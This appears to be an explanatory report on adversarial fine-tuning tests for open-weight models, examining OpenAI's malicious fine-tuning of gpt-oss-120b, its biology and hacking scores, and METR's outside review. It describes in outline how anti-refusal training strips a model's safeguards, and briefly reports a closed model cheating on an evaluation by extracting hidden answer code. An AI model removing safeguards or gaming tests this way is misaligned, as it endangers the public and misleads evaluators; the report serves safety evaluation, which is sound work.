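# Adversarial Fine-Tuning Tests as a Shared Standard for Releasing Open-Weight AI Models

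## Why an open-weight model is tested in altered form

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone may download, run and alter. In an adversarial fine-tuning test, a tester retrains the model as an attacker might, then measures its dangerous capabilities, all before the developer releases it. OpenAI ran this kind of test on gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models released on 5 August 2025, and used the results in deciding to release them.

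Until then, developers had mostly tested models in the form they were about to release. This makes sense for a model that stays on the developer's servers, since people will use it in that form. But once the weights are public, other people can change the model.

### What publication changes

A language model is, in practical terms, a very large file of numbers. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model responds to text. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that they capture what the model has learned, so whoever holds them can reuse or modify the model without the developer's help. The file can still fit on an ordinary laptop drive. The larger of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) takes up 60.8 gibibytes.

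A closed model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can watch for misuse, ban accounts, add filters or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face when the paper was written. It could stop offering the file, but it could not withdraw copies people had already downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that developers also cannot ensure that every existing copy receives a safety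 update.

The developer also cannot monitor how an open-weight model is used, because it runs on the user's own machine. With no traffic to inspect, the developer will usually not learn of misuse. The developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but users can leave them switched off.

The same loss of control makes open weights useful. A hospital can run the model without sending patient records to anyone, a small community can adapt it to a language that no large company will support, and safety researchers can study its internal workings. A developer therefore usually has to decide whether a particular model is safe to release permanently to everyone, including people who will change it, rather than whether openness is good in general.

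### Fine-tuning, refusals and what a model can do

The usual way to change a finished model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on chosen data or tasks. This costs far less than building the model did. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours on NVIDIA H100 chips. Casper and colleagues estimate that hostile fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even against a model that withstands thousands of small training steps, though they leave open how hard it would be to get suitable training data.

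Developers themselves use fine-tuning, among other things, to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with a weapon. Refusal is a trained habit, and more training can remove it. Fine-tuning that does this is called anti-refusal training.

An open-weight model can be compared to a moped. Mopeds in Europe are sold with a limiter that holds them to 45 kilometres an hour, but teenagers have long known how to remove it. An inspector who tests a moped as sold learns how fast it goes with the limiter on. To learn how fast a modified moped might go on the road, the inspector has to remove the limiter, tune the engine and have a good rider test it.

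Anti-refusal training teaches a model to stop refusing requests, and fine-tuning on difficult biology or hacking tasks improves its ability to do them. Both are forms of elicitation, which means using training, tools or prompting to bring out the most a model can do. Elicitation matters because a low score could mean either that the model cannot do the task or that the tester did not try very hard.

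Interpreting a score also requires a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which a developer or government requires more safeguards or withholds release. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for tracking capabilities that could lead to severe harm. The relevant threshold here is High, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats, beyond what they could manage without the model.

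Testers can't check this directly, because that would mean letting a novice try. They rely instead on proxy evaluations, which are harmless or partial tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. In one that OpenAI used, the tester plants a serious error in a common published laboratory procedure, describes the failed result and asks the model how to fix it. An untrained person trying to grow a pathogen would probably get stuck on similar problems, so a model that could always solve them would be worrying. For hacking, the usual proxy is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

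### How developers tested open models before August 2025

OpenAI described its test in a research paper published alongside the models, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). According to the paper, developers of recent open-weight models had previously estimated possible harm by reporting how readily the model refused unsafe prompts. The paper cites two reports, Google's on its Gemma models and Meta's on Llama 3.

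The description fits much of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues tuned the model's safety using two main measures. The violation rate is how often the model gives an answer that breaks a safety policy, and the false refusal rate is how often it refuses a harmless request. They needed the second because a model that refuses everything would be safe but useless. They measured both on internal sets of more than 4,000 prompts for each capability or language.

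That summary is a little unfair to the two reports, though. Meta also ran uplift studies, which measure how much a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. In one, 62 volunteers, half of them experienced in offensive security, attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet and then a similar one with Llama 3 as well. In another, teams of two spent six hours writing a plan for a fictitious biological or chemical attack, some with the model and some without. Neither study found a significant gain. Such studies come much closer to measuring what matters than a refusal rate does. But Meta reports adding search, scientific papers and code tools to the model, and does not mention retraining it for the task.

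Gemma fits the description even less well, because its safety table barely covers refusals. In *Gemma*, Mesnard, Hardin and colleagues (2024) reported scores on academic benchmarks for toxicity, bias and truthfulness. They acknowledged that they could not prevent bad actors from fine-tuning the model for malicious ends, that the release was irreversible, and that no established framework existed for evaluating the harms of open models. They justified the release by arguing that Gemma would have a negligible effect on overall risk because larger systems were already available. Google made much the same argument a year later in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), five months before gpt-oss came out.

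### What a test of the released version misses

Wallace and colleagues' main objection still holds after these corrections. Such tests evaluate the model as released, but a determined attacker will alter it first.

OpenAI's own figures show how much a model's behavior can differ before and after it is altered. On the company's standard set of requests for forbidden content, gpt-oss-120b responded acceptably at least 96 percent of the time in every category. It did about as well against known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model past its refusals. By the older standard, this model is well behaved. Wallace and colleagues also gave the released model a set of long questions about creating biological threats, and it scored zero because it refused to answer them. That score doesn't measure what the model knows, and OpenAI's anti-refusal training nearly eliminated refusals of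 unsafe prompts while leaving the model's general abilities intact.

People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues, so this does not take a rare kind of attacker. Researchers have tried to build models that resist such fine-tuning, and often report that their defences withstand thousands of hostile training examples. But Casper and colleagues find that when other teams attack the same defences, the best of them last for several hundred training steps.

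An attacker can also teach the model new skills in a dangerous field. Wallace and colleagues note that someone with no plan to do harm may also raise a model's dangerous capabilities, as a by-product of fine-tuning it to be better at general science or at defending networks.

Serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes serious computing power and expertise, so the people able to do it are mostly well-resourced. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) accepts this point but notes that one capable team can strip the safeguards and publish the altered model, which ordinary users can then download and run with no special skill. The difficulty of the attack therefore limits how many people perform it, but does much less to limit how many benefit.

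Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should assess an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, and they consider adversarial fine-tuning tests necessary before release. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models. The practice they recommend was rare. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for the ten most-downloaded families of open-weight language models released between January and October 2025, taking one from each developer. Only gpt-oss had reported tests of what happens when someone tampers with the model. The nine without reported tests included Z.AI's GLM-4.5. Casper and colleagues caution that developers may run tests without reporting them, so the count may understate how many did such testing.

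### gpt-oss and OpenAI's two questions

The two models are gpt-oss-120b, with about 117 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-20b, with about 21 billion. Both handle only text. OpenAI released them with a usage policy under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the work. The larger model runs on a single high-end processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller one needs as little as 16 gigabytes, so many home computers can run it.

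OpenAI first tested gpt-oss-120b in the form it planned to release and found that the model fell below the company's indicative thresholds for High capability in all three areas that the Preparedness Framework tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It then asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. To find out, OpenAI built deliberately dangerous versions of the model by a procedure it calls malicious fine-tuning (MFT). After testing these versions, which it has not released, it concluded that the answer to both questions was no.

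Testers assess absolute risk, the danger a model poses regardless of what else is available, by asking whether an attacker could bring the model to High capability. They also assess marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible, by asking whether the release would advance the capabilities of open models.

Wallace and colleagues hoped that other groups preparing to publish weights would use their method as guidance. Governments might want to go further and require every developer of a powerful open-weight model to run such a test before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes managing the misuse of open-weight models as "a shared international interest", because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse them once the weights are out. But turning a company's test of its own product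 into a rule between states raises three questions: what a result shows about the harm people could do with the model, how experts from outside OpenAI judged the way the company ran the test, and whether governments that compete over AI could agree on the same test and believe each other's results.

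## How OpenAI tested gpt-oss and what it found

OpenAI fine-tuned only gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two models. Wallace and colleagues made one dangerous version for biology and another for hacking, then tested each, mostly with evaluations that OpenAI already used on its closed models. They started from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved shortly before training finished. OpenAI used the released model for the model card. The checkpoint and the released model have similar abilities but slightly different scores, so it matters which publication a score comes from.

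### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

A worst-case estimate depends on who is attacking. Removing a model's refusals may cost only tens of dollars, so many people could do it. A rich government could train its own model and would have little use for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues chose an attacker between these extremes, who knows machine learning, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist data in the dangerous field and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. This attacker could not, however, build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

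That last assumption probably has more to do with skill than with money. The training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, which would cost $4.2 million at a round two dollars an hour. That is also a seven-figure sum, but it leaves out the staff, data and earlier experiments a developer needs before such a run can work.

OpenAI acted as the attacker in its own tests, with better resources than most real attackers would have. It used the training system it uses for its own reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It also had datasets that nobody outside the company has, and Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of them takes more expertise than a novice is likely to have. OpenAI gave itself these advantages deliberately, because if it could not make the model dangerous with them, a weaker attacker using similar methods probably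 could not either.

Wallace and colleagues describe their training only in outline, to avoid giving attackers instructions. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody has to write out how to do the task, as long as a person or a program can recognise success. Hacking exercises suit this method well because it is easy to check whether the model found the hidden text.

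Before release, gpt-oss had already had a lot of reinforcement learning on a broad range of problems. Wallace and colleagues therefore expected further training of this kind to improve the model in the specific areas they trained for, but not to make it much more capable in general.

They also kept the model on its highest reasoning setting throughout, which makes it reason longer before answering. In the model card, OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4 percent on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, at the low setting and 92.5 percent at the high one. A tester who used the low setting could badly underestimate the model even before fine-tuning it.

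### Removing the refusals

For the anti-refusal training, Wallace and colleagues added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly 0 percent. Tests such as GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, showed that the model had kept its general ability. This check is important because a model damaged by clumsy retraining would answer everything and still get low scores, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the original was harmless.

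OpenAI had already made non-refusing versions of several closed models, most recently ChatGPT agent, which it released in July 2025.

Removing the refusals could not raise the score much on most of OpenAI's tests, so any large improvement there had to come from something else. Most of the biology evaluations are harmless proxies that the released model was willing to answer, and it refused in large numbers on only one of the four main biology tests. It never refused on the hacking tests.

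### Training for biology

Wallace and colleagues tried to raise the model's biology scores by training it to use a web browser well and by giving it specialist data. The released gpt-oss could already browse, but they trained it further to switch between reasoning, searching and reading what it found, because OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing raises scores considerably on tests of biological risk.

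The specialist data included public sets of biology and chemistry questions, some about laboratory methods. OpenAI added internal sets on organic chemistry and practical laboratory know-how, the latter made with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. The mix also contained the anti-refusal training data and the browsing tasks OpenAI had used to train Deep Research, its web research tool.

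One dataset trained gpt-oss to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, the step-by-step procedures that scientists follow, because this was where the models fell furthest short of human experts in early experiments. Wallace and colleagues created the data by having o3, one of OpenAI's closed reasoning models, put errors into protocols from the internet. They added it after METR (2025), an AI evaluation organisation and one of the test's outside reviewers, recommended training on material closer to the evaluation.

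### What the biology tests measure

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs information and has to get experiments to work. The four main tests cover both needs to different degrees.

Gryphon Free Response requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release, and another language model grades them against detailed rubrics. This is the test the released model refused to answer. Human experts score roughly 20 percent on it.

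Tacit Knowledge covers the same stages with multiple-choice questions, but the questions are about things people mostly learn by working in the field. To answer, a person might have to track down whoever wrote a paper or have tried the procedure. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific never published the questions, so a model should not have seen them in training. The experts' most common answer was right 80 percent of the time, which is a demanding standard because a group's most popular answer is often better than any one member's. In the model card, OpenAI also gives a score of 63 percent for an individual expert at the 80th percentile, who did better than about 80 percent of the others.

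ProtocolQA is the test with serious errors planted in published protocols. OpenAI made 108 multiple-choice questions harder by asking for short written answers. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience also took the test. In the model card, OpenAI reports their median score as 42 percent and gives a higher baseline of 54 percent, which it describes as the experts' consensus score. Wallace and colleagues describe the same 54 percent as the 80th percentile.

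The protocols in ProtocolQA are on the internet, so a model may have read the correct versions during training. To get around this, OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench. It asked scientists to write out procedures they had used in their own labs that weren't available online. The scientists then described what would happen if someone did one step wrong, such as breaking up a tissue sample incorrectly, and the model had to identify the mistake. OpenAI received more than 100 protocols and kept 52. Twelve experts answered one question on each, and the 80th-percentile score was only 36.4 percent, which shows how hard it is to diagnose a failed experiment from a written description.

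### Biology scores before and after training

Wallace and colleagues tested the model at each stage. The table gives the scores in percent. The o3 column is for a version of o3 that had a web browser and did not refuse requests. The last column gives the main expert baseline for each test.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Refusals removed | With browsing | With biology training | o3 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
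| Gryphon Free Response | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 | about 20 |
| Tacit Knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 80 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 36.4 |

The score on Gryphon Free Response rose by far the most, and nearly all of the increase came from removing the model's refusals to give information it already had. On Tacit Knowledge, the gain came from browsing, which added more than 8 points. The model was already above the individual expert score of 63 percent before fine-tuning, and it remained below the consensus score of 80 percent afterwards.

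The model hardly improved at finding errors in protocols. The final version scored 1.7 points higher than the original on ProtocolQA, or about two questions out of 108, even though OpenAI had built training data specifically for this skill. It gained 2.7 points on TroubleshootingBench. Neither score came close to the expert baseline.

The specialist biology training required more expertise than any other part of the attack, but it added little. It raised the four scores by 0.3 to 4.6 points over a version that had no refusals and could browse. An attacker who skipped the biology data would have ended up with a model that scored nearly as well on these tests. This could mean that gpt-oss had little hidden ability left to bring out, or that OpenAI's data was too limited to bring it out.

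Wallace and colleagues also tried using more computing power on each answer. They had many copies of the model answer the same question independently and took the most common answer, a method that cannot correct a mistake most of the copies share. On Tacit Knowledge, the only test for which they report results, this did not raise the score.

The fine-tuned model was behind o3 on the two protocol tests and about level with it on the other two. Wallace and colleagues write that it beat o3 by one point on Tacit Knowledge, but their chart puts it about one point behind, and OpenAI's model card ranks o3 first. The difference is too small to matter.

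OpenAI also worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks from new technology. Four of its tests appear in the paper. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers the knowledge needed to work with a chosen set of pathogens, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers common laboratory methods. World-class Biology has 70 open questions that only a few experts could answer. The Virology Capabilities Test has questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Many include images, and since gpt-oss can only handle text, OpenAI used the 101 that don't need them.

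Gpt-oss did better relative to o3 on these tests than on OpenAI's internal ones. Wallace and colleagues report that the fully trained version scored 53.6 percent on the pathogen test, where o3 scored 49.0, and 48.8 percent on the molecular biology test, where o3 scored 47.5. On World-class Biology it trailed o3 by 47.9 to 54.8. The two models' averages over the three tests are nearly equal. OpenAI writes in the paper's abstract that fine-tuned gpt-oss "underperforms" o3, which is true of its internal tests but too strong for these.

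Besides setting exam questions, SecureBio gave the model long biological design tasks and had people probe it by hand for dangerous help, according to the model card. OpenAI reports that SecureBio found the fine-tuned model less reliable than o3 overall, with less depth. This is relevant because a person carrying out a long project would need a model that stays reliable from one step to the next, which separate questions do not test.

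In the model card, OpenAI interprets these results to mean that gpt-oss is strong at answering written questions about biology, including harmful ones, but not yet good enough at debugging complex protocols. OpenAI adds that a text-only model is of limited use for laboratory work that depends on visual observation.

### Training for hacking

OpenAI expects the worst harm from AI in cybersecurity to come from skilled attackers who use AI to automate the work that now limits how much they can do. A model that only helps them write code faster would matter much less, so OpenAI's hacking tests measure whether the model can break into systems by itself.

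Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges from public competitions, covering areas such as cryptography, website flaws, and taking programs apart to see how they work. Some challenges came from high-school and university competitions, and the rest came from a set that OpenAI had not sorted by difficulty. The model worked in an isolated computer environment with common security tools, where it could run commands and see the results. OpenAI kept the professional challenges for the final test so that the model could not score well by remembering challenges from its training.

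The model could also browse the web, which created a risk of cheating. People often publish solutions to competition challenges, and finding one doesn't show that a model can solve the challenge itself. Wallace and colleagues had o3 list websites with solutions, repeated the search a few times and blocked every site on the list. They also blocked pages that contained the hidden text and most pages that named the challenge. After that, they saw no cheating with the browser.

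The other hacking test used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to carry out a whole operation. In the hardest, it had to break into an online shop by moving between several machines and combining weaknesses, including leaked login details. OpenAI rated this range as medium and the other four as easy. The ranges are simpler than a real company's network, but they require planning that a single challenge usually does not.

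OpenAI never gave these hacking tests to human professionals, but Wallace and colleagues expect that a professional could complete all five ranges and most of the challenges. They say that a low score is a strong sign that a model lacks skills it would need for High capability, but that a high score would not prove it had reached that level.

### What the hacking training achieved

The fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original on professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI's model card puts the fine-tuned model's score 3 percentage points below o3's. The scoring was generous because it estimated how often at least one of 12 attempts at a challenge would succeed.

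On the cyber ranges, every model scored 0 percent without hints, including o3. OpenAI also gave the models a rough plan of the attack. OpenAI states in the model card that no model completed any range even with this help, while Wallace and colleagues imply some success with hints. In either case, the models were far from running such an operation alone. But because every model scored zero without hints, those scores cannot show whether gpt-oss was close to o3 or far behind, or whether the training had moved it any nearer to success.

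Wallace and colleagues explain the small gain in hacking by comparing it with biology, where most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from browsing. In hacking, there were no refusals to remove, and browsing rarely helped. The model did not try to open the browser in 74 percent of attempts, although it had trained with one, and it found something useful in only 4 percent.

OpenAI also examined how the model failed and found that most of the failures had little to do with hacking. The model ran commands that took too long and failed to identify why they timed out. It also stopped early and guessed, dropped promising approaches, misused its tools and made poor use of hints. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to carry out long tasks with tools, so a few hundred more exercises were unlikely to fix these problems.

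Wallace and colleagues tested whether other methods would do better. They tried supervised fine-tuning, training gpt-oss to imitate successful solutions from an internal forerunner of o3. They also had the model propose several next steps at each point and pick the best. No method added more than four percentage points, and none brought the model up to o3's level.

### How many attempts would it take?

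An attacker whose model is mediocre at hacking can run it repeatedly on the same challenge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 percent of them.

They fitted a curve to the scores they had measured and extended it. The formula for the percentage of challenges solved within k attempts is:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

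Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α (alpha) measures how much each new attempt adds. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, like rolls of a die. If α is below 1, later attempts add less because they tend to repeat earlier mistakes.

A model that keeps failing in the same way needs far more tries than its single-attempt success rate suggests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attempt in ten succeeds. The formula reaches 75 percent after 14 attempts if they are independent, but after 174 if α is 0.5.

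How reassuring the figure of 367 attempts is depends on the target. Each failed attack on a live network risks discovery, and Wallace and colleagues think that needing so many attempts would probably deter an attacker who wants to stay unseen. But someone searching open-source software for flaws can work unobserved on their own machines, and they accept that hundreds of attempts may be feasible for a well-resourced attacker of this kind. They also call the estimate naive, and it depends on the curve keeping its shape far beyond the part they measured.

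### Why OpenAI did not train for self-improvement

The Preparedness Framework also tracks AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the model itself more capable. Wallace and colleagues describe the High threshold for this category as equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024.

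They did not fine-tune gpt-oss for this because it was nowhere near the threshold and they thought some extra training was unlikely to change that. Its original training had already included many software engineering and research problems, so they expected it to have little untapped ability. OpenAI did run its usual tests, in which models fix real software bugs, reproduce code changes by OpenAI's own staff and try to replicate published AI research. In the model card, OpenAI reports that o3 and the smaller o4-mini did best on all of them, though the gpt-oss models were only two points behind o4-mini at reproducing the staff code changes.

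This argument is plausible but untested, since nobody tried the fine-tuning. The hacking results give it some support, because there too the model's main weakness was in carrying out long tasks, and extra training had not fixed it.

### Why o3 was the yardstick

OpenAI had already decided that o3 was below High capability in both biology and cybersecurity. If fine-tuned gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it would be below High as well. OpenAI could therefore compare the two models on the same tests, which is much easier than working out what score would show that a model could help a novice make a pathogen.

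Comparing gpt-oss with o3 is informative only if o3 is fairly near the High threshold. In biology it was near. METR describes o3 as close to High, and OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent, released less than three weeks before gpt-oss, as High. In cybersecurity, OpenAI judged both systems to be well below the threshold, so a model that scored below o3 was also well below it.

For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals, partly because it represents the most an attacker might get out of a closed model, whether by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. For hacking, they used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7 percent of the time.

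The biology result rests heavily on one skill, debugging protocols. METR points out that o3 had scored above the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA, which tests that skill, yet OpenAI had still judged o3 to be below High. METR therefore thought ProtocolQA might be especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High. On that test, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 11 points below o3 and nearly 26 below the experts. This is the clearest evidence in OpenAI's favour, and it deserves weight because a novice would probably get stuck when experiments fail. If gpt-oss had been good at debugging protocols, its other scores would have been much less reassuring.

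All these scores date from 2025, and newer models have far surpassed both gpt-oss and o3. By November 2026, OpenAI's web page for the paper by Wallace and colleagues linked to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and a specialised cybersecurity model. o3 is no more dangerous now than it was in 2025, so a model that scores below it is probably still below High. But a leading open-weight model released now would score above o3, so comparing the two would not show whether the new model had crossed the High threshold.

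### How OpenAI reached its conclusion

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews such tests, decided what level of risk gpt-oss posed, using evidence from Wallace and colleagues. The group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after the company had fine-tuned it with what OpenAI calls its "field-leading training stack".

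Outsiders can follow only part of the reasoning. The Preparedness Framework doesn't set a test score that makes a model High. The group considers test results, but it also judges the evidence as a whole, including how well the tests were done. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it uses a "holistic process" that also considers threat models and safeguards.

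METR raised the matter again after the paper came out. OpenAI then said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had set them. Readers of the paper can therefore see how far gpt-oss fell short of o3 and of human experts on each test, but not how far it was from OpenAI's thresholds.

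## How outside reviewers judged the test

OpenAI designed the test, ran it and decided what the results meant. Before releasing gpt-oss, it asked three outside reviewers to comment on the method: METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, calls this a methodology review, in which reviewers examine how a developer tested a model and suggest improvements but don't repeat the test.

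### What the reviewers received

According to METR, OpenAI first sent the reviewers an early draft of the paper by Wallace and colleagues, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of a fine-tuned model. That model was o4-mini, a closed model on which OpenAI had already tried malicious fine-tuning, not gpt-oss. The draft's preliminary results also came from o4-mini. OpenAI says the reviewers then questioned the researchers in an hour-long session.

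OpenAI took the reviewers' advice into account when it fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b. Because the review came before this fine-tuning, the reviewers could still change the test, but METR had to judge the method by how it had worked on a different model. METR relied on the published paper and OpenAI's own account to find out what OpenAI had changed.

OpenAI also decided what the reviewers could recommend. To be in scope, a suggestion had to improve elicitation or add an evaluation, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days using data it could obtain. That is enough time to add a dataset or rerun a test, but probably not to recruit novices and measure how much the model helps them in a laboratory, which would be closer to what the High threshold describes.

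METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider an actor with more resources than the attacker in the paper. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from that version without paying for the work. The omission is significant because Wallace and colleagues accept that well-meaning users may make a model more dangerous.

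### Why nobody outside OpenAI repeated the training

In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI explained why it thought outside reviewers would be more useful looking for gaps in its own method than doing worst-case fine-tuning themselves. Such fine-tuning needs infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have, so OpenAI thought an outside team working alone would probably not have discovered the worst case.

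This is partly convincing. A team that trained the model badly would have got low scores that were falsely reassuring. But a reviewer can test a dangerous model without training it. OpenAI had SecureBio evaluate the fine-tuned gpt-oss on biology, and it could have arranged something similar for hacking, where it reports no outside evaluation. An outside team could also have repeated the least demanding part of the training, the removal of refusals.

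Direct access can also reveal problems with the measurement. In June 2026, OpenAI let METR (2026) test GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, and read its raw reasoning. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The score depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. A reviewer who sees only another model's transcripts is unlikely to notice a problem like this.

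### What METR recommended

METR made 17 recommendations and classified six as high-urgency. It sent them to OpenAI, which passed them on to its researchers and its Safety Advisory Group.

Two of the urgent recommendations were about ProtocolQA. Because o3 had already beaten the experts on the other three biology evaluations METR considered, a mistake in ProtocolQA could change the overall conclusion.

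METR first asked for additional robustness checks. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated models' performance, so OpenAI fixed the problems and reran every model. OpenAI says in the model card that it also confirmed the model never refused these questions. As part of its response, it also built TroubleshootingBench, the test based on unpublished procedures.

METR's other request about ProtocolQA led OpenAI to create its training dataset of protocols with deliberate errors. This training makes the model's low score more informative, because without it a critic could have said that the model did badly because OpenAI had never tried to teach it the skill.

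The next recommendation was to plot how biology and hacking scores change as the model uses more computing power or more attempts. METR found such plots for one evaluation, but OpenAI writes that it added them for both fields. METR still counted the recommendation as implemented, which seems generous.

METR also wanted OpenAI to state how much computing power, skill and data it assumed a poorly resourced attacker would have. OpenAI added a description of the attacker it assumed to the paper but left estimates of future costs for later. These estimates matter because an attack that costs seven figures today may soon be affordable to many more people.

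After METR asked OpenAI to distinguish refusals from lack of ability, the company also published results for a version of the model changed only to remove its refusals.

The last urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for High capability and explain why ProtocolQA was among the tests. OpenAI explained that ProtocolQA measures error detection in a way its other tests do not, but did not publish the criteria. METR classified this recommendation as partially addressed and the other five as implemented.

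METR sorted its recommendations by type. The table shows how many it considers OpenAI to have implemented, with totals added in the last row.

| Type of recommendation | High-urgency | All |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional evaluations | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | 0 of 0 | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

OpenAI followed most of the advice about training the model harder, but it added only two of the six evaluations METR suggested. The deadline may partly explain this, since preparing a new evaluation usually takes longer than changing an existing one.

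### Eight recommendations or nine?

METR's table shows eight of the 17 recommendations as incorporated, but METR also writes that OpenAI indicated in the model card that it had incorporated nine. The difference most likely comes from the recommendation about criteria, which OpenAI lists as implemented but METR leaves out of the eight because OpenAI addressed it only partially.

OpenAI reports in the model card that the three reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers labelled high-urgency. The figure "9 of 17" does not appear there. METR may have taken its nine from the high-urgency count, in which case the near match with its own table is a coincidence.

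These totals are also hard to reconcile with METR's. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made five. But METR labelled only six of its own as urgent, which leaves six urgent ones for the others, one more than they made. OpenAI may have merged overlapping suggestions, or another reviewer may have considered one of METR's other recommendations urgent. The appendix to the model card also lists ten implemented recommendations rather than 11.

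Outsiders therefore can't trace every recommendation from the reviewer who made it to OpenAI's decision, though this doesn't change the evidence about gpt-oss.

### What OpenAI declined to do

OpenAI explains in the model card why it rejected three urgent recommendations. It doesn't name the reviewers who made them, but none of the three is among METR's six urgent items, so they probably came from SecureBio or Kang.

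One reviewer wanted OpenAI to use better scaffolding on all its evaluations. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools, work in steps or make several attempts. The reviewer suggested best-of-N, in which the model produces several answers or next steps and the system keeps the best one. OpenAI replied that it had already tried this in some places and expected to gain little more by rerunning everything. The hacking results support that expectation, but the evidence for biology is weaker because it comes from only one test.

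Another recommendation was to remove ProtocolQA from the capability thresholds, on the grounds that it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it provided a signal that no other test did, and considered wider changes to the criteria out of scope for this release. OpenAI was probably right to keep it, because dropping ProtocolQA would have removed some of the strongest evidence that gpt-oss was below High and made it easier for a future model to pass without showing that it lacked troubleshooting skill.

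The third proposal concerned an attacker who uses a strong closed model for the innocent-looking parts of a project and takes the parts it refuses to an open model. The reviewer suggested scoring closed models zero wherever they refused, then filling those gaps with answers from a model that did not refuse. OpenAI answered that its closed models rarely refuse harmless proxy tasks, except on Gryphon Free Response, so the exercise would show little about real malicious requests. That is a fair point about the proxies, but it doesn't make the attack less plausible. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI did not try the comparison on Gryphon Free Response, where closed models do refuse.

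OpenAI accepted several smaller suggestions. It ran the virology test without images to make comparisons with gpt-oss fairer, described the human experts more clearly, and had its own researchers check that the training settings were good. In total, it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations and published its reasons for declining three. It published no explanation for the other eight, which were less urgent, though METR reports that OpenAI gave it reasons for the recommendations it declined.

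### The dispute over unpublished thresholds

METR was most concerned about the missing criteria for High capability. It wanted to know, for example, which expert baselines counted, though it was not asking OpenAI to drop its "holistic" judgment.

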